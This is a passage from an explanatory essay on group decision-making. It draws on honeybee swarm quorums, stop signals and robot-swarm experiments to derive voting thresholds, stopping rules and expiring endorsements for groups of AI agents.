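Much of the disagreement comes from the choice of tasks. In the comparisons of debate and voting, every agent received the same question and no private facts, so the agents had little to share except their opinions. In the hidden profiles, agents held facts that others lacked. Separate votes are therefore the better default unless some agent knows, or could find out, something the others don't. In that case, the agents should pool their facts, and each should then judge the pooled facts alone. Li and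 colleagues' two-stage procedure comes close to this, although agents that argue against the leading option must know which option is leading.

Agents that pool facts will make more of the same mistakes because they all read the same evidence, and one false report can mislead them all at once. This is a good reason to record their verdicts before and after the exchange. If five of six agents change their minds after reading one agent's report, the operator knows which report to check before acting on it.

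## Deciding how much agreement is enough before acting

Even when agents judge options separately, the group needs a rule for when to stop collecting verdicts and act. Acting after two or three verdicts lets a couple of mistakes decide the outcome, while waiting for everyone to agree lets one stubborn agent block any decision. Biologists long thought that honeybee swarms waited for everyone to agree.

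### How scouts know that the swarm has decided

*Choosing a home* (Seeley and Visscher, 2003) tested whether scouts start preparing for departure when the dancers agree or when enough scouts are at one site. Agreement was a reasonable guess, because by the time a swarm takes off its dancers usually advertise only one site. But Lindauer had seen two of his 19 swarms take off while dancers were still advertising two sites, and nobody had seen a scout go around the cluster surveying the dances.

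The researchers set out two identical nest boxes for each of four swarms on Appledore Island. Each box had a glass wall that faced into a dark hut, so an observer could count the bees inside as well as those outside. At the swarm cluster, the researchers filmed the dances and recorded the piping, the sound scouts make when they vibrate against other bees to get them to warm up for flight.

In the third swarm, piping started twice on the first day while the dances were almost evenly split between the boxes, each time just after 15 to 20 bees had gathered at one box. So scouts do not need agreement among the dancers to start piping. Agreement was not enough in the fourth swarm, where nearly all the dances favoured one box from the beginning, but piping started only some 50 minutes later, when about 20 bees were at the box. It stopped when their number fell to about ten and resumed when the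 number recovered. In all four swarms, the start of piping coincided with a build-up of at least 10 to 15 bees at a box.

This was still only a correlation, since much else changes in a swarm while bees gather at a site. In their next experiment, published in 2004 and described in American Scientist, the researchers placed five good boxes close together. Scouts spread out among the boxes, so it took longer for enough of them to gather at any one. Each of four swarms also had a trial with a single box elsewhere on the island. All four took much longer to leave when there were five boxes, an average of 442 minutes after the first discovery, compared with 196 minutes for one box. The boxes were just as good in both trials, so the delay is hard to explain unless scouts respond to the number of bees at each box, though how they sense that number is unknown.

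Seeley and Visscher suggest why a quorum may serve bees better than unanimity. To check for unanimity, a scout would have to visit the dancers and keep a tally, which would be harder in a larger swarm. One scout dancing vigorously for a poor site could also hold up all the others while the swarm sat in the rain and used up its food. A scout can check a quorum at the site itself, and the number required can stay the same however large the swarm is. A quorum also reflects the choices of more scouts than are present at the site, because scouts spend most of their time at the cluster. When 15 bees are at a box, about 150 are making trips to it.

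The disadvantage is that a swarm sometimes takes off too early. The third swarm did so on its second day, when both boxes had many visitors. In the last 20 minutes, its scouts danced 2,824 waggle runs for one box and 360 for the other. The airborne bees split up around a building, and the larger party flew about 40 metres before it stalled. The swarm settled again and moved successfully about an hour later. One of Lindauer's swarms lost its queen in such a split, and losing the queen means complete failure for a swarm.

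Scouts reduce this risk by continuing to check after reaching a quorum. Piping stopped when the number of bees at the box fell, and it also stopped when storm clouds gathered, even though the box was still full of bees. A quorum therefore starts an hour or so of preparation that the scouts can still call off.

More checking at the chosen site cannot reveal a better site that the swarm has overlooked. In all five swarms that Seeley and Buhrman (2001) watched, including the one that chose a mediocre box, at least ten bees were outside the chosen box in the last hour or two before takeoff.

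### Speed against accuracy

Kevin Passino and Seeley published a computer model of the swarm's decision in 2006. They used it to simulate swarms that differed from real ones in one respect, such as the size of the quorum. According to American Scientist, swarms with a low quorum decided quickly but often badly, and raising the quorum made decisions slower and more accurate. A quorum of 15 to 20 bees balanced speed and accuracy well, and is close to the 10 to 20 at which real scouts begin to prepare. What counts as a good balance, however, depends on how one weighs a day's delay against a poor home.

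Rock ants, which also search for nests in groups, can adjust how much agreement they require to suit the circumstances. A worker that finds a promising nest leads others to it one at a time, which is very slow. Once enough ants are inside, the workers switch to carrying their nestmates there, which is much faster. Seeley and Visscher cite an experiment in which researchers controlled the number of ants in a new nest and found that the switch came at roughly 9 to 17 ants. *How ants use quorum sensing to estimate the average quality* notes that this threshold can change with conditions and the urgency of the move. Ants without shelter have good reason to accept less evidence than ants that have a sound nest and are looking for a better one.

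Ants can also avoid part of the trade-off by searching before they need to move. A few workers in each colony look for better nests all the time. Stroeymeyt, Giurfa and Franks (2010) found in *Improving Decision Speed, Accuracy and Group Cohesion through Early Information Gathering* that what ants learn in advance can make a later move faster and more accurate, and help the colony stay together. A population of AI agents could likewise keep a tested list of replacements for the services it depends on, so it doesn't have to start searching during an outage.

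### How much evidence a lead contains

Suppose that agents vote one at a time between two options, that each is right 60 per cent of the time, and that they err independently. The group stops when one option leads by *k* votes. As with the test results in the cascade example, each vote for an option multiplies the odds on it by 0.6/0.4, or 1.5, and each vote for its rival divides them by 1.5. If both options were equally likely at the start, the odds at the end are 1.5*ᵏ* to 1, however many votes the group needed to get there. The probability of a wrong choice is therefore

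1 / (1 + 1.5*ᵏ*)

The formula gives an error rate of 22.9 per cent for a lead of three, 11.6 per cent for five and 1.7 per cent for ten. With 0.7/0.3 in place of 1.5 and a lead of two, it gives 15.5 per cent, the same error rate as in the cascades.

Requiring a larger lead means waiting for more votes. Each vote adds an average of 0.2 to the right option's lead (0.6 − 0.4). If *e* is the probability of a wrong choice, the right option finishes *k* votes ahead with probability 1 − *e* and *k* behind with probability *e*, so its average final lead is *k*(1 − 2*e*). Dividing this by 0.2 gives the average number of votes needed, which is about 8 for a lead of three, 19 for five and 48 for ten.

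The statistician Abraham Wald developed tests of this kind in the 1940s. For a given error rate, no other stopping rule needs fewer votes on average. *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (2025) applied the rule to every step of a very long task, drawing answers from a language model until one led by *k*. The lead it needed grew only with the logarithm of the number of steps. For example, if a model is right 90 per cent of the time and has one wrong answer to choose from, it needs a lead of five for a 90 per cent chance of completing 1,000 steps without a mistake, and a lead of eight for the same chance over a million steps.

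These results depend on agents making errors independently. The table compares the agents that are right 60 per cent of the time with two other groups whose members are just as accurate individually. In the first group, two agents copy each independent vote. In the second, a fifth of the cases have a tempting wrong answer, and agents are right 20 per cent of the time on those cases and 70 per cent of the time on the rest.

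| Lead needed to stop | Average votes if independent | Errors if independent | Errors with two copies of each vote | Errors with tempting wrong answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 8 | 22.9% | 40.0% | 25.5% |
| 5 | 19 | 11.6% | 30.8% | 21.1% |
| 10 | 48 | 1.7% | 16.5% | 20.0% |

When agents copy each other, one agent and its two followers are enough to produce a lead of three votes, so a group that acts on that lead is no more accurate than a single agent. A lead of ten votes is equivalent to a lead of only four independent votes. Raising the threshold still improves accuracy, but the group has to collect about three times as many votes as it would without copying to get the same improvement.

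When some cases have a tempting wrong answer, raising the threshold soon stops helping. Increasing the required lead from five votes to ten roughly doubles the average number of votes, from 11 to 23, but lowers the error rate by only about one percentage point. The group chooses wrongly in nearly all the tempting cases, whatever the threshold. Quick agreement is not a sign that the answer is right, because the group reaches a lead of ten after an average of 17 votes in the tempting cases, compared with 25 in the others.

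*From Discovery to Decision* (2026) proves a related result for questions with many possible answers. When the most popular answer wins, gathering scattered wrong votes on a single wrong answer can lower the vote's accuracy but cannot raise it. A correct answer with 40 per cent of the votes beats six wrong answers with 10 per cent each, but loses to one wrong answer with 60 per cent.

### A lead, a count and a share

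A designer can define a quorum as a lead over the next option, a number of supporters or a share of the group. If 15 agents vote for one library and 12 for another, the first has a lead of three, a count of 15 and a share of 56 per cent. For the agents that are each right 60 per cent of the time, a vote of 15 to 12 is exactly as much evidence as a vote of three to none.

Bees act when the number of scouts at a site reaches a threshold, which a scout can check there without knowing how much support other sites have. But because this count leaves out support for other sites, two sites can reach the threshold at almost the same time. A count is also less efficient than requiring a lead over the alternative. If agents that each vote correctly 60 per cent of the time choose the first of two options to receive ten votes, they choose wrongly 18.6 per cent of the time and need at most 19 votes. Requiring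 a lead of five votes takes 19 votes on average and reduces the error rate to 11.6 per cent, although some decisions take much longer.

The count must also be able to fall when support does. The number of scouts at a nest box drops when they lose interest, but a running total of recommendations only grows, so even a poor library will reach any fixed total given enough time.

How much evidence a given share of votes provides depends on the number of votes. If agents choose between two options, are each right 60 per cent of the time and err independently, two-thirds support has a 40 per cent chance of being wrong among three agents, where it is a lead of one, but only a 1.7 per cent chance among 30, where it is a lead of ten. A required share can also be too high for a large group to reach. Among 1,000 such agents, about 600 will choose the right option, which is overwhelming evidence, but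 a group that requires two-thirds would almost never act on it.

### When a majority is the wrong threshold

Many decisions are about whether to do something at all, such as deleting old customer records. Here agents can approve a dangerous action or refuse a safe one, and the two mistakes seldom have the same frequency or cost. Marshall, Kurvers and colleagues (2019), in *Quorums enable optimal pooling of independent judgements in biological systems*, showed that a simple majority is often a poor rule in such cases. For a large group to decide well, the share of approvals it requires has to satisfy

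false positive rate < quorum < true positive rate

When agents vote on whether to approve an action, the false positive rate is how often one agent approves a dangerous action, and the true positive rate is how often it approves a safe one. In a large group of independent agents, the share that approves will be close to the false positive rate if the action is dangerous and close to the true positive rate if it is safe, so a threshold between the two rates separates the two kinds of action.

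Suppose agents have learned to be very careful, so that each approves 40 per cent of safe actions and 5 per cent of dangerous ones. If 20 of them vote and the group needs a majority of 11, it will approve almost no dangerous actions but only 13 per cent of the safe ones. If it needs only four approvals, it will approve 98.4 per cent of the safe actions and 1.6 per cent of the dangerous ones.

Suppose instead that agents are biased towards completing the task, and approve 95 per cent of safe actions and 60 per cent of dangerous ones. A group of 20 that required a majority of 11 would approve 76 per cent of the dangerous actions. It would have to require 17 approvals to do as well as the careful group does with four.

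With eager agents, majority voting can be less accurate than asking one agent. Suppose 70 per cent of proposed actions are safe, and each agent approves 95 per cent of safe actions and rejects 40 per cent of unsafe ones. One agent is then right 78.5 per cent of the time (0.7 × 0.95 + 0.3 × 0.4). A very large group voting by majority is right 70 per cent of the time, because most of its agents approve even the unsafe actions and so the group approves everything.

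Marshall and colleagues' analysis shows that when false positives are especially harmful, the best quorum is typically below one half. They assume that each member already allows for this harm by saying yes only when it is nearly sure, so even a few yeses are strong evidence. A designer who instructs agents to approve only what they are certain about, and then also requires a two-thirds majority, has allowed for the same harm twice.

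The same agents should still require more approvals when wrongly approving an action would do more harm. Each approval from a careful agent multiplies the odds that the action is safe by 0.40/0.05, or 8, and each refusal multiplies them by 0.60/0.95, or 0.63. If half of the proposed actions are safe, five approvals out of 20 give odds of about 33 to 1 that this one is, and six give odds of about 420 to 1. If approving a dangerous action is 100 times as bad as refusing a safe one, the group should require six approvals, which is more than four but still far short of a majority.

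These calculations again assume that agents err independently. Copies of a model can share an error, so a harmful action that looks safe to every copy will pass any threshold. The theory also describes a single vote, but Marshall points out in CORDIS's *How honeybees can help swarm robots*, an article from the European Commission's research service, that a swarm's decision is a continuing process in which bees influence one another.

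### AI groups that stop too early

Researchers often find premature agreement in groups of AI agents, but the term covers several problems. *Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) classified failures in the records of multi-agent runs and found premature consensus in 1,913 runs, some of which fell into more than one category. In 1,053, agents treated others' agreement as evidence without checking it. In 571, an early answer or a dominant agent fixed the direction of the discussion. Only 367 involved stopping while evidence was missing or incomplete. A higher quorum or a longer search would mainly have helped with this last group, since most of the others needed agents that judged for themselves.

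The simplest stopping rule for a debate is to end it when all the agents agree. *From Debate to Decision* (2026) found that this rule ended debates after an average of 1.4 to 1.8 rounds, depending on the subject, and settled between 88 and 98 per cent of questions. The rule also committed the group to every unanimous wrong answer, including those the agents had shared before the debate.

The paper instead proposes calibrating the stopping rule on questions with known answers. Conformal prediction, a statistical method, turns the agents' responses into a set of answers that are still plausible. The set is large enough to contain the right answer at least 95 per cent of the time, and the group acts only if a single answer remains. The group therefore holds back in some cases where its members agree but have often been wrong before. The guarantee is an average over questions similar to those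 used for calibration, so the group will still act on some unanimous mistakes.

The timing of agreement also matters, as *Stable Answers, Unfinished Reasoning* (2026) showed with single models. The researchers interrupted a model at intervals while it reasoned about a problem and asked for its current answer. If they stopped it as soon as three answers in a row agreed and the model was confident, 50.5 per cent of its answers were right, compared with 90.7 per cent when they let it finish the same problems. Agreement near the end was a much better sign, with the model right 90.4 per cent of the time when its last five answers were the same. Three successive answers from one line of reasoning are hardly independent, so the result applies more to polling the same agents repeatedly than to collecting separate verdicts.

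Groups can also stop exploring before they formally decide anything. Choi, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Do Multi-Agent LLMs Explore Each Other?*, had an agent delegate 50 arithmetic questions to two peers, one of which was right 60 per cent of the time and the other 50 per cent. The agent saw how each peer had done so far. In most of the 30 runs, it settled on one peer within a few rounds, often the worse one, and hardly ever tried the other again. Both GPT-5 and smaller models did this.

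Some mistakes are unavoidable in this test, because even with 25 questions per peer, the better peer would have come out ahead only about three-quarters of the time. But an agent that stops testing one peer after a few questions cannot discover its mistake. A standard algorithm that gives extra credit to the less-tested option did much better. In a larger experiment with groups, prompting agents to balance exploration against using what they knew often did worse than choosing peers at random, whereas building the extra credit into the selection rule improved results. Designers should therefore enforce exploration in code rather than request it in the prompt.

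Groups of agents also search more successfully when their starting points are randomised. In *Collaborative Spatial Learning with Multi-LLM Agents in Networked Social Experiments* (2026), groups of 16 agents had 15 rounds to find the highest point of an unknown landscape. Ordinary groups got close to the peak in 25 to 54 per cent of games, depending on the landscape, compared with 62 to 76 per cent for groups with randomised starting points.

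### How shared results locked in a hiring preference

Gao and Bai (2025), in *Collective Bias Emerges Even from Rational Social Learning*, showed that a group can stop exploring too early even if its members share all their evidence. Ten agents acted as hiring managers. In each round, each manager hired from one of ten groups of candidates and learned whether the hire succeeded. Some managers saw only their own results, while others also saw everyone else's choices and results.

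Sharing results helped when one group of candidates was better than the rest. GPT-4o agents that shared results earned 4.75 per cent more over 200 rounds than those that worked alone, and human participants who shared earned 17 per cent more over 50 rounds. When all ten groups were equally good, sharing had no such benefit but made hiring far more unequal. GPT-4o agents that shared results made about 80 per cent of their hires from a single group, while those that worked alone made between 5 and 15 per cent from each group.

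The preference came from early luck. Suppose candidates from every group succeed half the time. If managers make three hires from each of ten groups, there is a 74 per cent chance that all three hires from at least one group will fail (1 − 0.875¹⁰). Managers who share results all see these failures and turn to groups that look better, so nobody learns that the failures were bad luck. Managers who work alone have bad luck with different groups, so someone keeps hiring from each group.

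Gao and Bai used entropy to measure how concentrated hiring was, with lower entropy meaning that more of the hires went to fewer groups. Sharing results reduced entropy by 58 per cent for GPT-4o, 49 per cent for people and 11 per cent for simulated managers who updated their beliefs by Bayes' rule. The last figure matters most for the theory because these managers had no prejudice and made no reasoning errors. *Rational Social Learning Makes Group Hiring More Efficient and Biased*, a preprint version of the study, reports the same pattern among hiring professionals.

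The harm fell on the groups that the managers stopped hiring. The managers themselves lost nothing, since all the candidates were equally good. An employer in such a market also could not have known that its preference was arbitrary, because it no longer had recent results from the other groups. Models newer than GPT-4o may explore more, but the Bayesian managers show that better reasoning does not remove the effect.

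The experiment also qualifies the earlier advice to share evidence and withhold verdicts. That advice works when the evidence doesn't depend on what the group prefers, as with a fixed set of test files. But when agents learn about an option only by choosing it, their preferences determine what evidence they get. In Gao and Bai's simulations, the bias shrank but did not disappear when managers explored more, or when they started by assuming that untried groups were good.

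### Setting a quorum

Suppose a company's payment system has begun charging some customers twice, and a group of agents must choose a fix. The agents should not start counting support until they have searched for a while. If each agent has a 10 per cent chance of finding the best fix, the group needs 22 independent searches for a 90 per cent chance of finding it.

Nobody knows that 10 per cent in advance, but the agents' reports can help estimate it. A method devised by Alan Turing and I. J. Good estimates the chance that another search would find something new as the share of reports that describe something nobody else reported. If 20 agents each report one fix, and three of those fixes have only one finder, the estimate is 15 per cent. However, copies of one model tend to propose the same fixes, so a low estimate may mean only that this model is unlikely to find more. The coordinator should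 also have several agents test every candidate, so that one unlucky test cannot eliminate the best fix.

Only verdicts that agents recorded before seeing anyone else's should count towards the quorum. If the agents are copies of one model, the coordinator should count how many independent agents they are equivalent to, instead of counting each copy. For example, ten copies equivalent to 1.4 independent agents should not satisfy a quorum of five.

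The threshold should depend on how much a mistake costs compared with another verdict. For the independent agents that are right 60 per cent of the time, raising the required lead from three to five adds about 11 verdicts to the average decision and prevents about 11 mistakes in every 100 decisions, so it is worthwhile if a mistake costs more than about 100 times as much as a verdict. Raising the lead from five to ten is worthwhile if a mistake costs more than about 300 times as much. If a fifth of cases have tempting wrong answers, that figure rises to about 1,100, and one decision in five is still wrong with a lead of ten. The money would be better spent on a different kind of evidence, such as running the fix on a copy of the payment system.

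When agents decide whether to approve or refuse an action, the operator should first use past cases with known outcomes to measure how often a single agent approves safe actions and how often it approves dangerous ones. Dangerous cases are usually scarce, so the operator may need to construct some. The measurements will go out of date when the operator changes the model or the prompt, since either change can make agents more or less willing to approve.

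Once the group reaches its quorum, it should prepare to act but keep checking. *Reaching Agreement Among Reasoning LLM Agents* gives an example in which, after the others share their reasoning, one of three agents finds an error in its own, and the answers become 13, 17 and 13. A count one round earlier would have found no majority for 13. The coordinator could set up the fix and run its tests while agents look for new objections, and cancel if support falls below the quorum. This is useful only if the agents are examining new evidence, because agreement that lasts while they reread one another's opinions may show only that they have persuaded one another.

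Finally, the group needs a time limit, because a lead can take a long time to build when two options are almost equally good. If agents are equally likely to vote for either option, reaching a lead of *k* takes *k*² votes on average, so a lead of ten takes 100. The winner is then random, so a coin toss between two equally good fixes would work just as well.

The operator should decide beforehand what happens if time runs out before the agents reach a quorum. Automatically lowering the quorum would suit a choice between harmless options, but for a dangerous action the default should be to do nothing or to take a temporary step, such as suspending payments. *Sequential Consensus for Multi-Agent LLM Debates* (2026) applies Wald's test to debates. If the agents have not agreed when time runs out, its method reports this and shows a person the most confident individual votes, so that the person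 sees the disagreement instead of a narrow majority that looks like a decision.

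## Letting support fade and breaking deadlocks

A group with a well-chosen quorum can still split between two options. Two of Lindauer's swarms took off without agreement and, like Seeley and Visscher's third swarm, divided in the air, with the halves heading in opposite directions. One was the swarm that lost its queen, but the other settled again, agreed on a site and moved there.

In *Moving without a purpose*, Makinson and Beekman tested whether a swarm can find its way before it has finished choosing a nest site. They offered each swarm four nest boxes and forced the bees into the air by scraping them off their board while scouts were still advertising several sites. None of the eight swarms reached a box, and only three moved at all, by 5 to 10 metres. Two control swarms, scraped off only after piping had peaked, did reach a box, so the scraping does not explain the failures.

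One of the eight swarms had been dancing vigorously for a single box, so agreement among the dancers was not enough. Makinson and Beekman suggest that only scouts that have encountered a quorum at their site guide the swarm. A swarm with quorums at two sites would then have two groups of guides leading it in different directions. They have not tested this idea directly.

Red dwarf honeybee swarms often take off while their dancers are still advertising several sites, and they seem to fly in the average of the advertised directions. These bees nest in the open and are not particular about the exact spot, so a compromise works for them. A swarm that needs a hollow tree would find nowhere to nest halfway between two of them. Agents choosing between two incompatible software libraries also have no workable compromise.

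### Why support needs renewing

Each scout's dances fade over time, which helps protect the swarm against splits. Their steady decline suggests an internal cause rather than anything the scout learns about rival sites. A site therefore keeps its support only if it continues to attract new scouts.

Scouts rarely switch from dancing for one site to dancing for another. Much of the disagreement ends because supporters of poorer sites stop dancing sooner and fewer recruits replace them, so the swarm doesn't have to persuade every supporter of a losing site.

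### Who stops whom

Scouts also interrupt one another's dances with stop signals. For *Stop Signals Provide Cross Inhibition in Collective Decision-Making by Honeybee Swarms*, Seeley et al. (2011) filmed 40 dancing scouts in two swarms. Other bees gave 23 of them a total of 109 stop signals. The sender typically followed a dancer for about three circuits before giving the signal by butting her. One signal seldom has an immediate effect, but the dancers stopped an average of 36 seconds after the signals began.

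In 109 dances from three more swarms, the signals clustered near the end of the dance. Longer dances received few signals midway. They would have received many if signals and endings had simply both become more likely as a dance went on. The researchers concluded that the signals make bees stop dancing, but they did not test this by delivering signals themselves.

To find out which bees send the signals, the researchers took two swarms, one at a time, to an island without natural cavities and offered each swarm two identical nest boxes. They marked the scouts at one box with pink paint and those at the other with yellow. They filmed the dances and held a microphone near one dancer at a time. Before the swarms had decided, dancers received 213 signals from scouts of the other box and 24 from scouts of their own.

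Once piping had begun, dancers received 185 signals from the other box's scouts and 210 from their own, roughly in proportion to the number of scouts from each. At that stage the signals seem to shut down all recruitment, which helps bring all the scouts back to the cluster before it flies. In two further swarms, which had only one box to consider, 26 per cent of dancers received stop signals before the decision, compared with 66 per cent when there were two boxes. Four swarms are a small sample, but the difference between rivals and allies is very large.

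A stop signal during nest choice doesn't show that a site is bad. Foragers that have been in a fight at a food source send stop signals to dancers that visit the same source, so they have experienced the danger themselves. But a scout that interrupts a dancer for a rival nest site may never have seen that site. In this experiment the boxes were identical, so the signals could not have reflected a fault in either.

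### Why equal options deadlock

Pais, Hogan and colleagues (2013), in *A Mechanism for Value-Sensitive Decision-Making*, analysed a model that combines fading support with stop signals. Let *y*₁ and *y*₂ be the shares of scouts committed to sites 1 and 2, and *y*₀ = 1 − *y*₁ − *y*₂ the share that is uncommitted. Without random noise, the shares change over time *t* at the rates

d*y*₁/d*t* = γ₁*y*₀ + ρ₁*y*₁*y*₀ − α₁*y*₁ − σ*y*₁*y*₂

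d*y*₂/d*t* = γ₂*y*₀ + ρ₂*y*₂*y*₀ − α₂*y*₂ − σ*y*₁*y*₂

Each equation has four terms:

- γ (gamma) is the rate of discovery, at which uncommitted scouts find the site on their own.
- ρ (rho) is the rate of recruitment, at which dancers win over uncommitted scouts.
- α (alpha) is the rate of abandonment, at which supporters give up without any outside influence.
- σ (sigma) is the rate of cross-inhibition, at which stop signals from one site's supporters make the other site's supporters uncommitted.

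Pais and colleagues set the rates of discovery (γ) and recruitment (ρ) equal to a site's value *v*, and the rate of abandonment (α) equal to 1/*v*. Scouts therefore find a better site faster, recruit for it faster and support it for longer. Linking discovery to value is only a modelling convenience, since a good cavity can be hard to find.

Fading alone can settle a choice between unequal sites. Leaving aside discovery and stop signals, a site gains support only while *vy*₀ is greater than 1/*v*, so the uncommitted share of scouts must exceed 1/*v*². This threshold is 25 per cent for a site of value 2 and 11 per cent for a site of value 3. As the uncommitted share falls from 25 to 11 per cent, the better site is still gaining support while the poorer site is losing it.

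Equal sites behave differently. Subtracting one equation from the other gives the rate of change of the lead, *D* = *y*₁ − *y*₂:

d*D*/d*t* = *D*(*vy*₀ − 1/*v*)

When two sites have the same value *v*, a small lead for one of them grows if the uncommitted share of scouts is above 1/*v*² and shrinks if it is below. Without stop signals, two sites of value 3 end up with 48 per cent of the scouts each, leaving just under 4 per cent uncommitted. That is below the 11 per cent threshold, so any lead that arises by chance disappears. March-Pons, Ferrero and Miguel (2024), in *Consensus formation and relative stimulus perception in quality-sensitive, interdependent agent systems*, found the same deadlock between equally good and equally easy-to-find sites in a version of List and colleagues' model, which has no stop signals.

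Stop signals remove scouts from both sites at the same rate, σ*y*₁*y*₂, so they do not change the lead directly. Their effect is to return scouts to the uncommitted pool, where the larger group can recruit more of them than the smaller one. With σ at 4, an even split would leave 19 per cent of scouts uncommitted. This is above the threshold, so a tiny lead grows until one site has 78 per cent of the scouts and the other 11 per cent. The swarm escapes the deadlock whenever σ exceeds

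4*v*³ / (*v*² − 1)²

Scouts must aim the signals at dancers for rival sites. If they stopped every dancer they met, including those for their own site, the larger group would lose more of its members and its lead would shrink. Seeley et al. compared these rules mathematically and found that untargeted signals left the swarm deadlocked between equal sites. A rule by which scouts converted rivals directly to their own site also led to deadlock if support faded even slightly.

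### Waiting for a better option

The level of inhibition (σ) needed to break a deadlock falls as the sites improve. It is 8.6 for two sites of value 1.5 but only 1.7 for two sites of value 3. A swarm with σ at 4 will therefore choose one of the two better sites at random, but remain split between the two poorer ones, with a third of the scouts committed to each. The remaining third are uncommitted and free to find a better site.

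When Pais and colleagues simulated this situation, the swarm stayed deadlocked between two poor sites until scouts found a better third site, which it then chose. If no better site turns up and the swarm is running out of food, a gradual increase in σ will eventually force a choice between the poor ones.

The bees' process differs from counting votes until one option has a large enough lead. *When natural selection should optimize speed-accuracy trade-offs* points out that the standard model of such a count responds only to the difference between two options, so it treats two terrible options the same as two excellent ones. The model of the bees also responds to how good the options are.

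It is less clear that real swarms use this strategy. Pais and colleagues cite the swarms that chose one good box over four mediocre ones, and think these swarms must have stayed undecided until scouts found the good box. But scouts also advertised the good box far more, which could explain its late wins even if the swarms were never deadlocked. The gradual increase in σ comes from a simulation, not from observations of swarms. In the model, stronger inhibition also increases the smallest difference in value that the swarm can reliably detect.

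### Testing the rule on robots

*Bio-inspired decision making in robot swarms under biases* (Zakir, Carletti and colleagues, 2025) compared cross-inhibition with direct switching. According to the AlphaGalileo press release *Bee-inspired algorithm helps robot swarms reach consensus*, Andreagiovanni Reina of the University of Konstanz led the work, which appeared in Nature Communications in 2026.

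The robots had to decide whether red or blue tiles covered more of the floor. Each robot supported one colour at a time, estimated that colour's share of the tiles as it wandered, and broadcast its opinion for longer if the estimate was high. Under direct switching, a robot adopted the opinion of a random neighbour. Under cross-inhibition, a robot that heard an opposing opinion became uncommitted, and only uncommitted robots could adopt a new one. The researchers simulated swarms of 100 robots and ran 24 experiments with 50 physical robots.

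Some updates did not reflect the other robots' opinions. A robot could take its opinion from the single tile beneath it, hear from a stubborn robot that never changed its opinion, or receive a message that an attacker had altered. All three have the same effect in the researchers' equations, where η (eta) is the probability that an update is one of these three kinds. The robot runs varied only the use of single tiles, so the conclusions about stubborn robots and altered messages rest on the equations, which Zakir and colleagues warn may miss differences that matter in small or scattered swarms.

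Direct switching produced a stable majority only when η was at most about 5 per cent on a floor divided 52 to 48, or about 10 per cent on a floor divided 55 to 45. Cross-inhibition produced a clear majority up to an η of about 40 per cent if robots also became uncommitted when this outside information contradicted them, but only up to about 17 per cent if they instead switched sides immediately. Becoming uncommitted before changing sides was therefore useful even when the contradiction did not come from another robot.

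The table shows where the simplest version of the equations settles for a very large swarm. The better option has quality 1 and the other 0.92, and the outside information favours neither.

| Updates that ignore the group (η) | Direct switching: share for the better option | Cross-inhibition: winner's share if the better option wins | Cross-inhibition: winner's share if the worse option wins |
|---|---|---|---|
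| 5% | 77% | 97% | 97% |
| 20% | 58% | 86% | 84% |
| 40% | 53% | 53%, with 30% uncommitted | Cannot persist |

Direct switching always returns to the same weak majority. Cross-inhibition produces a much stronger majority, but at low and moderate η that majority can persist for either option, depending on the starting numbers and on chance.

The equations also show how large a head start the worse option needs. Let *q* be its quality divided by that of the better option. With η at zero, the swarm is balanced between the two outcomes when the worse option has 1/*q*² times as many supporters as the better one. That is 1.18 times as many for a *q* of 0.92, and four times as many for a *q* of 0.5. Cross-inhibition is therefore most likely to entrench a mistake when the options are similar in quality and the worse one gets ahead early. Random fluctuations can also tip the balance, but they are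 smaller in large swarms, which chose the worse option less often.

Biased information caused different failures under the two rules. In one set of runs, 5 per cent of updates came from single tiles, and the less valuable colour was easier to find. When only about a quarter of the tiles had the better colour, direct switching left the swarm evenly split. Cross-inhibition always produced a majority, though sometimes for the worse colour.

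To measure accuracy, Zakir and colleagues counted how often at least 75 per cent of the swarm chose the better option within a time limit. Direct switching did better on this measure when the options clearly differed in quality and robots rarely updated their opinions independently of the group. But in many of these successes, the swarm passed 75 per cent only briefly, without reaching lasting agreement. Cross-inhibition was faster under most conditions, and its decision time hardly changed between 50 and 250 robots, whereas direct switching became slower as the swarm grew.

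A moderate amount of outside information could make cross-inhibition more accurate by removing the stable majority for the worse option, as in the last row of the table, but it also weakened the majority for the better option. This supports keeping some members in direct contact with the evidence, though it is a poor reason to add random errors to a system on purpose.

### What *Waggle* tested on language models

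Zou and colleagues gave a population of language models rules similar to those of the bees. Their agents exchange short records about named claims. Each record has scores for novelty, support and conflict, and expires after a limited number of rounds. An agent that passes on a record cannot raise the record's scores and must reduce the number of rounds it has left. Agents can commit to a claim and withdraw if verified evidence contradicts it.

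In one experiment, researchers introduced contradictory evidence after the agents had committed. They tested groups of 32 and 64 agents on a pursuit task and a task with scattered information. They counted a group as recovered if it withdrew the old commitment and built a replacement that the new evidence supported. Groups recovered in 80.0 per cent of 200 cases when the model had only learned to imitate GPT-4o's decisions, and in 88.5 per cent with the full training method. Both versions had expiring records, conflict scores and reversible commitments, so the difference measures the effect of the training.

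Zou and colleagues also removed these features separately. Recovery collapsed when agents could not handle conflict or reverse a commitment. This was almost certain to happen, because recovery was defined as dropping a commitment in response to a conflict. The result for expiry is more informative. Without expiry, most of the recovery remained, but groups took longer to build a replacement and to clear obsolete records.

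Expiry alone was not enough for good performance either. On the scattered-information tasks, groups of 64 agents that followed a hand-written rule with expiring signals did barely better than groups that sent ordinary messages, and both did far worse than the trained agents. Much of the trained agents' advantage must therefore come from what they had learned about when to share, object or commit.

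*Waggle* does not test cross-inhibition, because its agents withdraw in response to evidence against a claim, whereas bees stop dancers simply for supporting another site. The late-evidence experiment did not offer agents two equally good options, include hostile members or compare a pause with immediate switching.

### Rules for AI agents

An agent's endorsement of a shared resource should expire unless someone checks the resource again. Suppose agents test a software library ten times a week, and each successful test adds an endorsement that lasts two weeks. A library that passes 90 per cent of its tests will have about 18 endorsements at any time, and one that passes 30 per cent will have about six. If an update breaks the better library after a year, its endorsements will disappear within two weeks. If endorsements never expired, it would still have about 468.

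An agent must run a new test to renew an endorsement. If it only reads the old one, it adds no evidence and could preserve a mistake indefinitely. This matters because the agents in the song experiment showed little tendency to correct an early lead on their own. Endorsements must also last long enough for the quorum to be reachable. If they lasted only one week, the better library would have about nine and could never reach a quorum of 15.

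Warnings, unlike support, should not expire on a schedule. If one agent discovers that a library deletes files under rare conditions, the warning should remain until someone shows that the fault is gone, because few agents will encounter it again. The language-model evidence for expiry comes from *Waggle*, where it helped groups replace outdated commitments sooner. The schedule proposed here is extrapolated from that result and from the bees.

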